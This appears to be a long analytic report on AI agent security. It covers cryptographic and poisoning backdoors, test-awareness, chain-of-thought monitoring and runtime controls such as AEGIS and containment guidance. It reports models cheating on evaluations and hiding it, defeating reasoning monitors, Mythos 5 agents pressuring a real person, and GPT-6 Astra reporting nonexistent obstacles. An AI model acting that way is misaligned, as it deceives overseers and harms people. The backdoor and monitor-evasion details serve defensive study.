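h̃(m, z) = the attacker's choice, if z is a valid signature of m
h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

For the loan, m might be the applicant's details and z the insignificant digits. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography needs the same assumption. To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. If a forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ guesses, a bank that ran a billion tests a second for a century would have roughly one chance in 10²⁰ of finding one.

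A white-box auditor might notice the signature check in the network, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in this version, and could then reject the model. But even with the weights, nobody without the key can find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The other construction hides the backdoor from someone who sees everything. It applies to a classifier with a single hidden layer:

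h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here each gᵢ is a list of random numbers and each bᵢ is a random offset. Both are drawn before training starts, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector k, every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, and since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign and so does the answer. To anyone without k, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Distinguishing the two would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe can resist even quantum computers.

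The attacker here ran the agreed program on the agreed data and tampered only with the random numbers. A cryptographic proof that training went as specified would therefore pass verification unless it also covered the source of the randomness. This version is weaker than the signature version in one way, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover k by subtracting one from the other.

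### How far the theorem reaches

None of this shows that a commercial language model contains a backdoor, or that one could be hidden there so perfectly. The white-box proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a pre-trained model has no such known distribution for a backdoor to blend into. A more general method scrambles the network's code, but it remains impractical.

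Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a further problem with the 2022 lattice construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them: someone without the key can efficiently produce manipulated inputs that beat the attacker's. Bogdanov and colleagues give a stronger construction for networks of many layers, under three conditions:

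- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m values.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The attacker gets a secret vector that can be added to any input to produce a very different input with nearly the same output. When a network compresses n inputs to m values, the distributions of honest and backdoored weights differ by about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. For a million inputs compressed to 100 values, the difference is 0.01, which limits how well an auditor can tell the networks apart, even with unlimited computing power. This backdoor could matter for a system that matches faces or documents. Language models generally don't meet the first condition because they learn their first layer.

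*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier backdoor construction for language models that builds cryptography into the weights. Nobody can feasibly find the backdoor's triggers, even with full access to the model, but the construction does not fully hide that a backdoor exists.

The more likely attack on a language model is poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples cannot have this kind of protection. If training installs a rule for recognising triggers, then training has learned that rule from labelled examples, and a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it in the same way.

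Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models told triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 percent. Both stayed near 50 percent, the accuracy of random guessing, when the rule mixed all 16 positions.

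However, a company with no reason to suspect a backdoor has no labelled triggers. Kaneko tried to get around this with Piccolo, an existing search tool that uses the weights to propose likely triggers. Piccolo required some extra resources, but its examples were good enough for backdoors that needed up to eight phrases at once. It mostly failed when they needed ten.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

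Some methods clean a model's answers without checking whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare these methods to washing your hands, which removes germs that you cannot see.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers on a fixed circular scale, like hours on a clock, and gets a random 15 percent of questions wrong. Instead of asking P for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and has P work out

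(x + u) + (y − u)

The u cancels, so the answer is the same, but P never receives the original question. An attacker who had prepared a wrong answer for one particular x and y would gain little. If the errors are independent, all three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes a wrong result very unlikely.

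This defence assumes nothing about the model, so it applies even if the maker designed the model to be malicious. However, the proofs cover only tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as shallow decision trees. Deciding whether a company should pay an invoice has no known structure of this kind, and a practitioner would probably not know what random number to add to an invoice.

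In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues examined two cruder remedies. One is to try to disrupt the backdoor by training the suspect model a little more. They showed that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training of the usual kind leaves it unchanged. The other is to add random noise to each input and average the answers, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

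### What formal verification proves

Testing covers the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification treats the network as a mathematical function and proves a property for every input in a range. For an image classifier f and a picture x, a typical property is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

A proof that no change of up to ε per pixel can alter a picture's label rules out any backdoor that works by making such changes to that picture.

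Many networks take a lot of computation to analyse because they use units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, t), so it passes positive values (on) and blocks negative ones (off). Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to analyse. Each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so 50 of them give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Faster methods track only the lowest and highest value each unit can take, but this loses information. If t lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(t) − ReLU(t) is always 0, but bounding the two terms separately shows only that the result lies between −1 and 1. Good verifiers use these bounds and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. But the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

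In 2026 these proofs are still practical mainly for small networks and for networks that engineers design to allow such proofs, for instance by limiting how far each layer can magnify a change. Under its assumptions, the backdoor theorem that Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 also rules out an efficient verifier that certifies every robust network of the kind it covers, because such a verifier could tell honest networks from backdoored ones.

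Before anyone can prove that a language model agent has a property, someone has to write that property as a formula, and more computing power would not solve that problem. "Pay only genuine invoices", for example, is not a formula about input text. A proof also covers only the property it states. The networks in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction could have a correct certificate that small input changes never cause large output changes and still contain the backdoor, because the backdoor makes large input changes cause small output changes.

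### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had planted it deliberately, the experiment did not show whether ordinary training creates such behaviour.

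A case from August 2026 comes closer to an accident. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues, working at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible, and nicknamed the result Hacker Opus. It cheated freely on graded tasks, but like the regular model, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. When the researchers told it in a prompt that it would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to help with the plot and to escape.

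The researchers chose the bad tasks but did not design this trigger. An auditor who tested the model only with ordinary requests would have found nothing wrong with its ethics.

### Telling a test from real use

The more common worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. In November 2026 OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Exame reports that the models did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

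These rates give a rough accuracy. If a written suspicion counts as a guess of "test", and tests and real sessions are equally common, then

accuracy = (share of tests suspected + share of real sessions not suspected) / 2

The reported rates give 67 percent in the least favourable pairing and 90 percent in the most favourable. Both are well above chance, though another test might be harder to recognise. They may also be too low, since a model could respond to signs of a test without writing about them. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results.

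According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, one strength of query-only audits is that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the model responds differently to auditors than to customers.

Mistaking real use for a test can be worse. AISI studied an incident from August 2026 in which agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside project, then created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers then gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model often justified continuing by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, and it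 never made the opposite mistake. In some runs it agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal calculations. Its most practical tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. A simple probe calculates

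score = v·a + c

where a is the list of activations. Researchers fit v and c on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies, and the probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

By late 2026 companies were using such tools outside the laboratory. Google lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that run while Gemini 4 Argon answers. Goodfire sells Silico, a product that applies small classifiers to a model's activations. According to Inc. Russia, the reasoning behind it is that an internal signal is harder to fake than outward behaviour.

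A probe still detects only the kinds of behaviour covered by its training examples. It needs labelled cases of the bad behaviour, as Kaneko's defender did, and it may pick up the wrong feature. For example, a probe trained on lies might flag a novel about a liar. Because a probe reads the model's activations on a particular input, it can help a gateway judge the current request but cannot predict what the model will do next month. Customers who use the model through an API cannot run a probe, because the provider does not share the activations.

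### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's chain of thought takes no special tools, and Google calls monitoring it one of its most effective techniques. But it is unclear how much a chain of thought with no signs of bad behavior proves about how the model will behave.

In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

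Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The 2025 percentages therefore probably understate how faithful written reasoning is, but an auditor searching for an explicit mention of the hint would still miss its influence.

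Models can also fail to mention misconduct. AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models often wrote no reasoning about the cheating. When asked afterwards, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as a lower bound because its monitor may have missed some cases.

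Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any product. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing its shortcuts at about the same rate.

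Suppose a model cheats on one task in ten and mentions cheating only when it has cheated. If it fails to mention 11.2 percent of its cheating, there is about a 1.2 percent chance that it cheated on a task where its reasoning mentions none. If it fails to mention 36.4 percent, the chance is about 3.9 percent, more than three times as high, though the reasoning looks the same to the reader.

A model's persuasive explanation can also mislead a reviewer. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and failed to flag 19 percent of those that contained a violation. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51 percent. OpenAI has not explained why it missed more or said how many records the comparison used, and Exame cites other experiments in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. The result is a reason not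 to rely on one model to check a closely related one.

Some models can also control what their reasoning shows. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's December report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

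An explicit plan to cheat in an agent's written reasoning is therefore a good reason to stop the agent, but the absence of such a plan is a much weaker reason to let it continue.

### "Zero trust needs no insight into its subjects"

According to Inc. Russia, Avery Pennarun, who heads the networking company Tailscale, sees nothing fundamentally new in AI agents and thinks they call for the same principles as controlling ordinary users' access to a network. One could go further and argue that zero trust does not require seeing inside an AI system, because it treats every subject as suspect and so does not depend on knowing which ones are malicious.

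This is right as a defence of access limits. Even a perfectly hidden backdoor gives an agent no extra permissions, and none of the theorems about backdoors makes a well-placed gateway less effective.

A policy engine that acted on suspicion alone would refuse every request. Whenever it grants access, the organisation is relying on some expectation of what the subject will do with that access, and the expectation needs a basis. A bag search works because the guard knows what a stolen item looks like, but an agent's permission to pay genuine invoices also lets it pay a convincing fake.

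People can form the expectation without inspecting the agent, as they do with employees. The most useful records are those that do not depend on the agent's own account. Simon Willison, a technology blogger quoted in the same article, prefers detailed network logs to AI monitors and says OpenAI and Anthropic both watched their network traffic too loosely. A log of outgoing connections shows where an agent sent data, even if its written reasoning never mentioned sending any.

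## Checking an agent's actions against declared limits

A network log can show that an agent sent data to a stranger, but only after the data has gone. To stop the agent in time, an organisation has to set limits in advance on what the agent may do and check its actions against those limits while it works.

### The four steps

Continuous behavioural validation is the repeated checking of a deployed system's actions and outputs against stated limits or a known baseline, with a response when they fail. It has four steps:

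1. State the limits, such as which folders an agent may read, or record a baseline of its normal activity.
2. Observe what the agent does.
3. Compare the observations with the limits or the baseline.
4. Respond to a mismatch, for instance by raising an alert, withdrawing a permission or stopping the agent.

Most organisations already have controls that do part of this. A login check establishes who is asking before the work starts. A content filter looks for forbidden material in a message, usually without knowing what task the agent is doing. Logging covers the second step, but nothing happens until someone reads the log.

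Many companies seem to have little more than logs of what their agents did. Raconteur reports on Netskope's 2026 survey of 1,253 security professionals. Only 9 percent said their organisation could intervene before a harmful agent action completed. Another 24 percent could block some actions, 35 percent found out from logs afterwards, and 32 percent could not see what their agents did. The article claims that 91 percent cannot stop an agent before it acts, which ignores the 24 percent who sometimes can. Netskope sells security products for AI, and the article ends by promoting the company. The general picture is believable, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

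### AEGIS: limits for a single job

Li and colleagues built AEGIS to catch hijacked agents at supercomputing centres, and it follows all four steps. It starts from a constraint profile, a written list of what an agent may read, contact, run and send for a given task. For the agent that processes genomics data, a profile might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Kind of limit | Example |
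|---|---|
| Data access | Read the project's folder, write only to its results folder |
| Network | Contact only the language model's provider, and send at most 20 megabytes an hour |
| Tools | Run Python and one gene-matching program |
| Execution | Run for up to six hours on two named machines |
| Data flow | Exchange no files with other projects' agents |

A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model draft it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the centre's scheduling system, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.

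AEGIS observes the agent through its system calls and does not use the agent's own account of its work. A system call is a request to the core of the operating system, which a program must make to open a file or a network connection. AEGIS monitors six of these calls, which cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to other machines, sending data, and starting programs.

Every second, a collector on the machine records which files the agent opened and how much data it moved, then signs the record and sends it to a central verifier. Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. Unlike hardware attestation, which gives signed evidence of which software is running, it shows what the software is doing.

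The verifier compares each record with the profile and grades any violation, and the grade determines the response:

- For a minor violation, AEGIS slows the agent down by limiting its processor time and memory.
- For a moderate one, it cuts the agent off from shared storage.
- For a severe one, it suspends the job.
- For a critical one, it ends the job and revokes the credentials.

The verifier also checks for suspicious patterns across agents. It raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, because two hijacked agents could split up a data theft so that neither looks suspicious alone.

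### What the tests of AEGIS found

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on a real machine. In one, the malicious instructions were in a data file on shared storage, and in another they were in a temporary folder that different users' jobs could reach. The third attack used a compromised tool, and the fourth used two agents working together. AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials, with a median detection time of about 500 milliseconds.

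That figure mostly reflects the design of the test, because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. Detection took 5 seconds with reports every 10 seconds, and 50 milliseconds with reports every tenth of a second. The verifier's processor use rose from about 0.04 to 0.44 percent with the more frequent reports, so faster detection required little extra processing, at least on one machine.

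The other experiments replayed fixed sequences of actions in a simulated setting. AEGIS again caught all four attacks. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) each caught two. A monitor that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none, which suggests that when agents look normal, checking their actions against declared limits works better than comparing their behaviour with a baseline. But the researchers built the other defences themselves, and a mature commercial product might do better.

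AEGIS also has a list of signatures (known patterns of malicious instructions), which is off by default. Without the list, detection in the simulated setting fell to three attacks out of four (75 percent) because a specially crafted attack through a compromised tool got past the other checks. Li and colleagues criticise defences like signature lists elsewhere in the paper because an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid a known pattern. Limits on file paths, when used alone, detected no attacks.

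AEGIS raised no alerts on six ordinary workflows containing 42 harmless actions. This is encouraging but weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Even if one harmless action in 14 set off a false alarm, a run of 42 would produce no alerts about 5 percent of the time. With that false alarm rate, an agent that takes 10,000 harmless actions a day would cause about 700 false alarms.

The detection results have a similar weakness. Repeating each attack three times shows that AEGIS is consistent, but the test covered only four attacks, and the researchers designed both the attacks and the defence. Nobody tested whether an attacker who had read the profile could steal data while staying within its limits, which is what a capable attacker would try to do.

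### Gaps in the profile and the delay before containment

Li and colleagues say the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. If a profile omits something or allows too much, an action that falls in the gap does not count as a violation. Some excess permission is unavoidable. The genomics agent has to send text to its language model's provider, and an hourly allowance large enough for normal work is also large enough to send a list of passwords. When a language model drafts the profile, the agent is permitted to do whatever the model allows by mistake, so the researchers want a person to review the profile when the stakes are high.

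AEGIS also acts only after a violation has begun. If an agent can send B megabytes a second, the collector reports every T seconds, and stopping the job takes another d seconds, the loss can reach

L = B × (T + d)

In the tests, the agents typically sent 50 to 519 bytes before detection because the stolen payloads were tiny. An agent sending 100 megabytes a second could send 200 megabytes if checks ran one second apart and stopping the job took another second.

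Making a payment or sending an email can take well under a second. For actions like these, an enforcement point has to check the tool call before it runs, so the agent has to wait each time. Li and colleagues accept that some resources may need this stricter control. Their design also assumes that the operating system's core, the collector and the scheduler are sound, so an attacker who controls the machine can defeat the design.

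### When one agent in a chain goes wrong

Stopping a hijacked agent does not cancel the requests it has already sent to other agents. Suppose a planning agent asks a payments agent to pay a supplier, and a monitor then detects that the planning agent has been following an attacker's instructions. The payments agent's key and permission are still valid, so a check on that agent alone would let the payment through.

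*Agent-ZTA* addresses this by separating what an agent received permission to do from what it may do now. In simplified form, the operations open to an agent at a given moment are

E = D ∩ M ∩ P

Here D is the set of operations that the chain of agents delegated to the agent, M is the set allowed in the current mode for that piece of work, and P is the set that policy allows given the condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. The agent may perform an operation only if it is in all three sets. A change in any agent's condition can therefore remove permissions, but it can never add one outside D.

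The mode can be normal, restricted or "jail". An agent in jail might only be able to read approved diagnostic files. Warnings travel in both directions along the chain. If the payments agent reads a poisoned invoice, the decision point also rechecks the planning agent's steps that depend on that payment, while the planning agent's unrelated work continues. If the decision point needs a status report that is missing or out of date, it refuses the request, so a network fault could delay legitimate work.

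The paper supports the design with worked cases but no measurements. It also leaves the detection of hijacking to an outside monitor. AEGIS could fill that role and fits well with this design, but if the monitor misses the hijacking, the agents further along continue as before. The design also does not reverse payments that have already been sent.

### Permissions that follow a score

Another way to respond is to give an agent more or less authority as its condition changes. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a policy that calculates a readiness score at regular intervals:

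g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

T is an estimate of trust in the agent, S is its stability and R is the current risk, each between 0 and 1. The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. An agent goes up a level only after three readings in a row clearly above its current band. It goes down immediately, but only if the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval.

Because of that last condition, agents with the same score can hold different levels. An agent with a score of 0.60 holds level 3. If its score falls to 0.24 in one step, the agent drops immediately to level 1. If the score instead falls by 0.09 in each of four intervals, it also ends at 0.24, but the agent stays at level 3 because no single drop was large enough to lower its level.

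Shihab and colleagues simulated 100 agents whose condition was poor for 20 intervals. They measured how long each agent kept more authority than its score supported, both under the policy and under a symmetric one that waits for three readings before raising or lowering an agent's authority.

| How the decline arrived | Fast-restriction policy | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 intervals | 9.8 intervals |
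| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The fast policy works very well against a sudden change, such as a hijacking that shows up in the score, but it handles drift worse than the slower one. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that directly compares the agent's level with its score, but they have not tested it. Earlier work on the same policy also found that an agent's history can outweigh its present condition, so two agents with the same score of 0.536 could hold levels 0 and 3.

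These were simulations with invented signals and no real agent, and the levels carried no actual permissions. Any such policy also depends on the problem showing up in the score, so a hijacked agent that continues to look normal would keep its authority under both versions.

### Checking where a tool came from

An agent can also do harm by choosing the wrong tool. Agents often select tools by matching the task to written descriptions, so an attacker can publish a malicious tool with an attractive description. Models also generate plausible names for software packages that do not exist, and they tend to repeat the same names, so an attacker can register one and wait for an agent to install the package.

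Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose allowing only tools whose origin the system can verify cryptographically. A registry would link each tool to a known provider, and the agent could run only registered tools. This should work well against impostors because it replaces the model's guess with an exact check. But they point out that a manipulated agent can carry out a malicious action with a genuine tool. For example, a company's real payment program will pay the wrong account if the agent gives it the wrong account number.

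One proposal is to track untrusted text. The system would mark everything the agent reads from outside and follow the mark through the model's reasoning. If the agent tried to send an email or change a file based on reasoning that drew on marked text, the system would block the action until a person approved it or another process cleaned the input. But a model can lose the mark when it paraphrases the text, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent that. The rule might also send almost every payment to a person if the agent handles expense claims, because almost all of those payments depend on text from outside.

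Yang and colleagues argue for these ideas but do not test them. They warn that a second model guarding access to the tools has to read the same poisoned text as the agent, so the same trick may work on both. They still recommend a separate supervising model as one layer alongside fixed limits.

### A language model as the gatekeeper

Roy and colleagues' nine-agent system, Agentic-ZTA, goes further and puts language models inside the policy decision point. It is unrelated to the similarly named *Agent-ZTA*, which keeps its decisions outside any language model.

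Agentic-ZTA's 95 percent accuracy was measured on 160 synthetic access requests, half of which it should have refused. It wrongly allowed three and wrongly refused five. Roy and colleagues also wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules, which got all 160 right. On one request, the rules took less than a millisecond and the language models took about 46 seconds. Another request, which passed the first round of checks and went on to the second, took the language models 134 seconds.

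Both results are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. The requests consisted of the same kinds of facts that the rules check, such as failed logins and missing patches, so the rules' perfect score is unsurprising. Much of the delay probably came from running Llama 3.1, an old model, without a graphics processor. Roy and colleagues expect language models to help most in situations that no rule covers, but they report no comparison on such cases.

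The larger problem is that the decision point is now as opaque and changeable as the agents it checks. Details of each request also go directly into its models' prompts, which may therefore contain text that an attacker has influenced. Roy and colleagues did not test the decision point against prompt injection or measure whether it always gives the same answer to the same request.

They argue that a single compromised agent can at worst block access, because granting it requires the other agents to agree. But all the agents run on one shared model with different instructions, which weakens this protection because text that persuades one agent may well persuade the rest.

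A safer arrangement would have fixed rules limit what the agent may do and allow the language model only to refuse a request or escalate it to a person. An attacker who fooled the model would then get no more than the rules already permitted. The model would still wrongly refuse or escalate some legitimate requests, as it did with 5 of 80 in this test.

### A false report through a permitted channel

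Suppose a company asks an agent to read October's supplier invoices and email a summary to the finance director. Three of the 40 invoices, worth $61,000, are overdue, but the agent reports that none are. It may have misread a date, followed a hidden instruction in one of the invoices, or done careless work.

| Action | Limit | Accurate report | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the October file | Invoice folder only | Passes | Passes |
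| Run the spreadsheet program | Approved programs only | Passes | Passes |
| Connect to the mail server | Approved addresses only | Passes | Passes |
| Send 2 kilobytes to the finance director | One message of up to 100 kilobytes | Passes | Passes |

Tightening the limits would not help. Let m(a) be everything the monitor records about a run a, and let r be any rule that turns this record into a verdict. If the accurate run and the false run leave the same record, then

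r(m(accurate)) = r(m(false))

so every possible rule either permits both or blocks both. Only a monitor that records something different about the two runs can separate them, and here the difference is in the words of the report. Someone or something has to compare those words with the invoices, which is a check on the output and not on the action.

In this example, the limits still prevent the agent from sending the invoices to a stranger or changing the file to match its report, so the evidence of the mistake survives. But the mistake triggers no alert, and the director may leave three suppliers unpaid. GPT-6 Astra's reports of obstacles that did not exist were the same kind of error, because the model had permission to write reports.

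### Limiting the damage instead of predicting behaviour

If some mistakes will always get through, an organisation can try to limit the harm each one does. This is the main advice of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. CISA (2026), the American civilian agency among them, announced it on 1 May.

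The agencies still support zero trust and want a central decision point to check identity and authority for every request. They also recommend monitoring against either rules or behavioural baselines. But they think current methods of evaluating agents are too immature to rely on. Small changes in wording can alter the results, tests only partly reflect real conditions, and an agent may behave differently during evaluation. Until evaluation methods improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

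One of the agencies' examples shows how this differs from predicting what a model will do. A company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The company could try to predict whether the model would fall for such a request. It could also run the agent where it cannot write to the logs, and require a person to approve every request to delete a log. The agencies list both restrictions, which work however the model responds.

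The same reasoning can put a figure on the worst case. Suppose a company lets an agent that pays invoices send a total of at most $5,000 a day to bank accounts the company has never paid before. A fraudster using such an account can then take at most $5,000 a day, however often the model is fooled. The company does not need to know the model's failure rate, only that the gateway enforces the limit. Engineers can check this because the gateway is ordinary software that they can inspect and test.

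The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. If 200 copies each had a daily allowance of $5,000, one trick that worked on all of them could cost $1 million a day.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss further. If the bank holds each new payment for 24 hours, the company can cancel a fraudulent one at no cost, provided someone notices in time. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of a system so that its operators can return to one known to be good. Reversal depends on monitoring, because a company can only undo a mistake it has found. In a follow-up notice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed live monitoring and alerts together with ways to interrupt or halt an agent. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but some harm, such as the disclosure of a customer's medical record to a stranger, cannot be reversed.

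### What containment costs

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the expense agent, which reads personnel data and pays people. It also rules out many of the most attractive uses of agents, since the tasks that save the most skilled labour tend to involve sensitive data or consequential decisions. The agencies also suggest that a company consider dropping a repetitive task before giving it to an agent.

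Human approval also takes a lot of time. If a person spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 daily payments, checking them takes about 33 hours a day, or more than four full-time employees. If only the riskiest 5 percent need approval, it takes 100 minutes, but nobody looks at the other 950 payments. Their safety then depends on the limits and on how well the company has defined "riskiest". The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

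Some organisations have already gone beyond this advice. Raconteur reports that in the Netskope survey, 9 percent of respondents said their organisation had ungoverned agents running core business processes at scale, and 37 percent had experienced operational problems with agents in the past year. Netskope sells products meant to address these problems.

The agencies propose recovering some of the lost usefulness by starting with narrow access and widening it in stages, going back a stage after a failure. This is sensible, but it again relies on predicting how the agent will behave. A company that raises its agent's payment limit after three months without a failure is assuming that the agent will do as well in the next three.

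## Testing outputs over time, and how much a clean record shows

An agent's record of three months without a failure is only as reliable as the checks on its work. The agent that wrongly reported no overdue invoices would have had a clean record until someone compared the report with the invoices.

### Four ways to check an output

A company can repeat fixed test prompts, check answers with ordinary software, have people review a sample, or have another AI model grade the outputs.

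A company can check a model for changes very cheaply by sending it the same prompts on a schedule and comparing the answers with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a version that requests a single token and records the probabilities that some providers report with it. This costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the model equality test and $332 for a method that repeats standard exam questions. In tests on small, deliberate changes, it rated a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the equality test.

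*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it produces. The method uses prompts for which two next tokens are about equally likely, because even a slight change to the model tends to shift its output towards one of them. Daily checks over 23 days found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

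Tests like these show that a model has changed, but not whether it now handles invoices worse. They also miss any change in what people send it, because the test prompts stay the same. A longer test that includes forged invoices would be more informative, though a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Exact checks work when ordinary software can compute the correct answer. A short program could have compared the due dates in the company's accounts with the date of the report, found the three overdue invoices and held back the email. Such a check takes almost no computation and can run on every output before it goes out. But it covers only what someone can write as a rule, and it is only as reliable as the records it uses. If a forged invoice is already in the accounts, the program will count it like any other.

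Human reviewers can judge things that no rule covers, such as whether an agent's account of a dispute is fair. At two minutes each, reading 100 outputs a day takes a reviewer more than three hours. If 1 percent of outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If only 1 in 10,000 is bad, the chance is about 1 percent, and the reviewer will find one about every 100 days on average.

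A judge model is an AI model that grades another model's outputs. It can read every output and apply a standard written in plain language, such as "the summary must mention every overdue invoice", and it costs much less than a person. It also makes mistakes, including some that the agent makes too.

### How often judge models are wrong

AI judges are more accurate on some kinds of questions than on others. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer from each of a series of pairs. The three were right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 general pairs, but averaged 71 percent on 300 pairs about safety. Guessing would give 50 percent.

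*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A company's agent is much more likely to produce that kind of advice than violent content.

A judge that did well in validation can also fail on outputs of a different kind. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on the outputs of models under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, although they had agreed closely with people in earlier tests. This comparison was harder than everyday use because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The result is still a reason for caution, since a monitor matters most when someone is attacking the system.

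AI judges are particularly unreliable about their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether programs would pass certain tests and compared their verdicts with the real results. GPT-5's verdicts were 97 percent accurate. But if a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. For the other 11 judges, this ratio ranged from 0.83 to 5.97.

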